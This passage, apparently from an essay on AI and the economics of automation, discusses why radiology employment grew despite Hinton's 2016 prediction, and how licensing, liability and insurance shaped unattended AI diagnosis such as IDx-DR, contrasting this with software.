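In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Karpathy told Patel that the prediction had turned out very wrong and that the profession was growing. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Meanwhile, 48 percent of respondents to a 2024 European Society of Radiology survey used AI in their practice, up from 20 percent in 2018. But AI mostly marks or sorts images for a radiologist, as in the Swedish breast screening trial.

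Karpathy's explanation was that reading images is only one of many parts of radiology, a messy job that also involves dealing with patients. Patel suggested another possibility. If AI does 99 percent of a job and only a specially trained person can do the rest, that person becomes more valuable, and wages rise until AI can do the last 1 percent and then collapse. Karpathy doubted that this was happening in radiology. If it were happening, rising employment would be poor evidence that automation is far away.

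The law is a separate obstacle. Licensing rules determine who may make a diagnosis, and liability rules determine who pays when it is wrong. Better reliability helps with both, since it gives regulators a reason to approve a system and reduces the number of claims, but where the law requires a human signature, even a reliable system still needs one.

Liability also changes who bears the cost of an error in the break-even formula. When a radiologist signs a report, the radiologist's insurer shares the loss from a mistake, but when an AI works alone, the loss falls on the hospital or the developer. A developer that sells one model to 1,000 hospitals could face claims from all of them at once over a single flaw, which is much harder to insure than the unrelated mistakes of 1,000 doctors. Karpathy raised insurance and the law as open questions for AI agents, but he did not include them in the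 constant amount of work he assigns to each nine.

An AI system for eye disease shows how much these arrangements matter. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4 percent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without it, both below one nine (90 percent).

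IDx-DR could work alone at that level because it performs one narrow task. Patients with a positive result see a specialist, and the others are tested again in a year, which gives the system a second chance to find slow-moving disease it missed. Its maker also agreed to be liable for its mistakes and carries malpractice insurance. These conditions allowed unattended diagnosis to begin years before AI had the reliability that the nines argument would seem to require.

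Programmers, by contrast, usually need no licence to release software, and software companies' contracts typically limit their liability for defects. That may explain part of the difference in speed between programming and radiology, but code is also easier to test and to undo, so comparing the two fields can't show how much of the difference is due to the law. Comparing different kinds of software would be a better test. Regulators examine the software in pacemakers but not the software behind most websites. If AI came to write as much of the pacemaker software as of the website software, that would suggest regulation slows automation much less than it now appears to.
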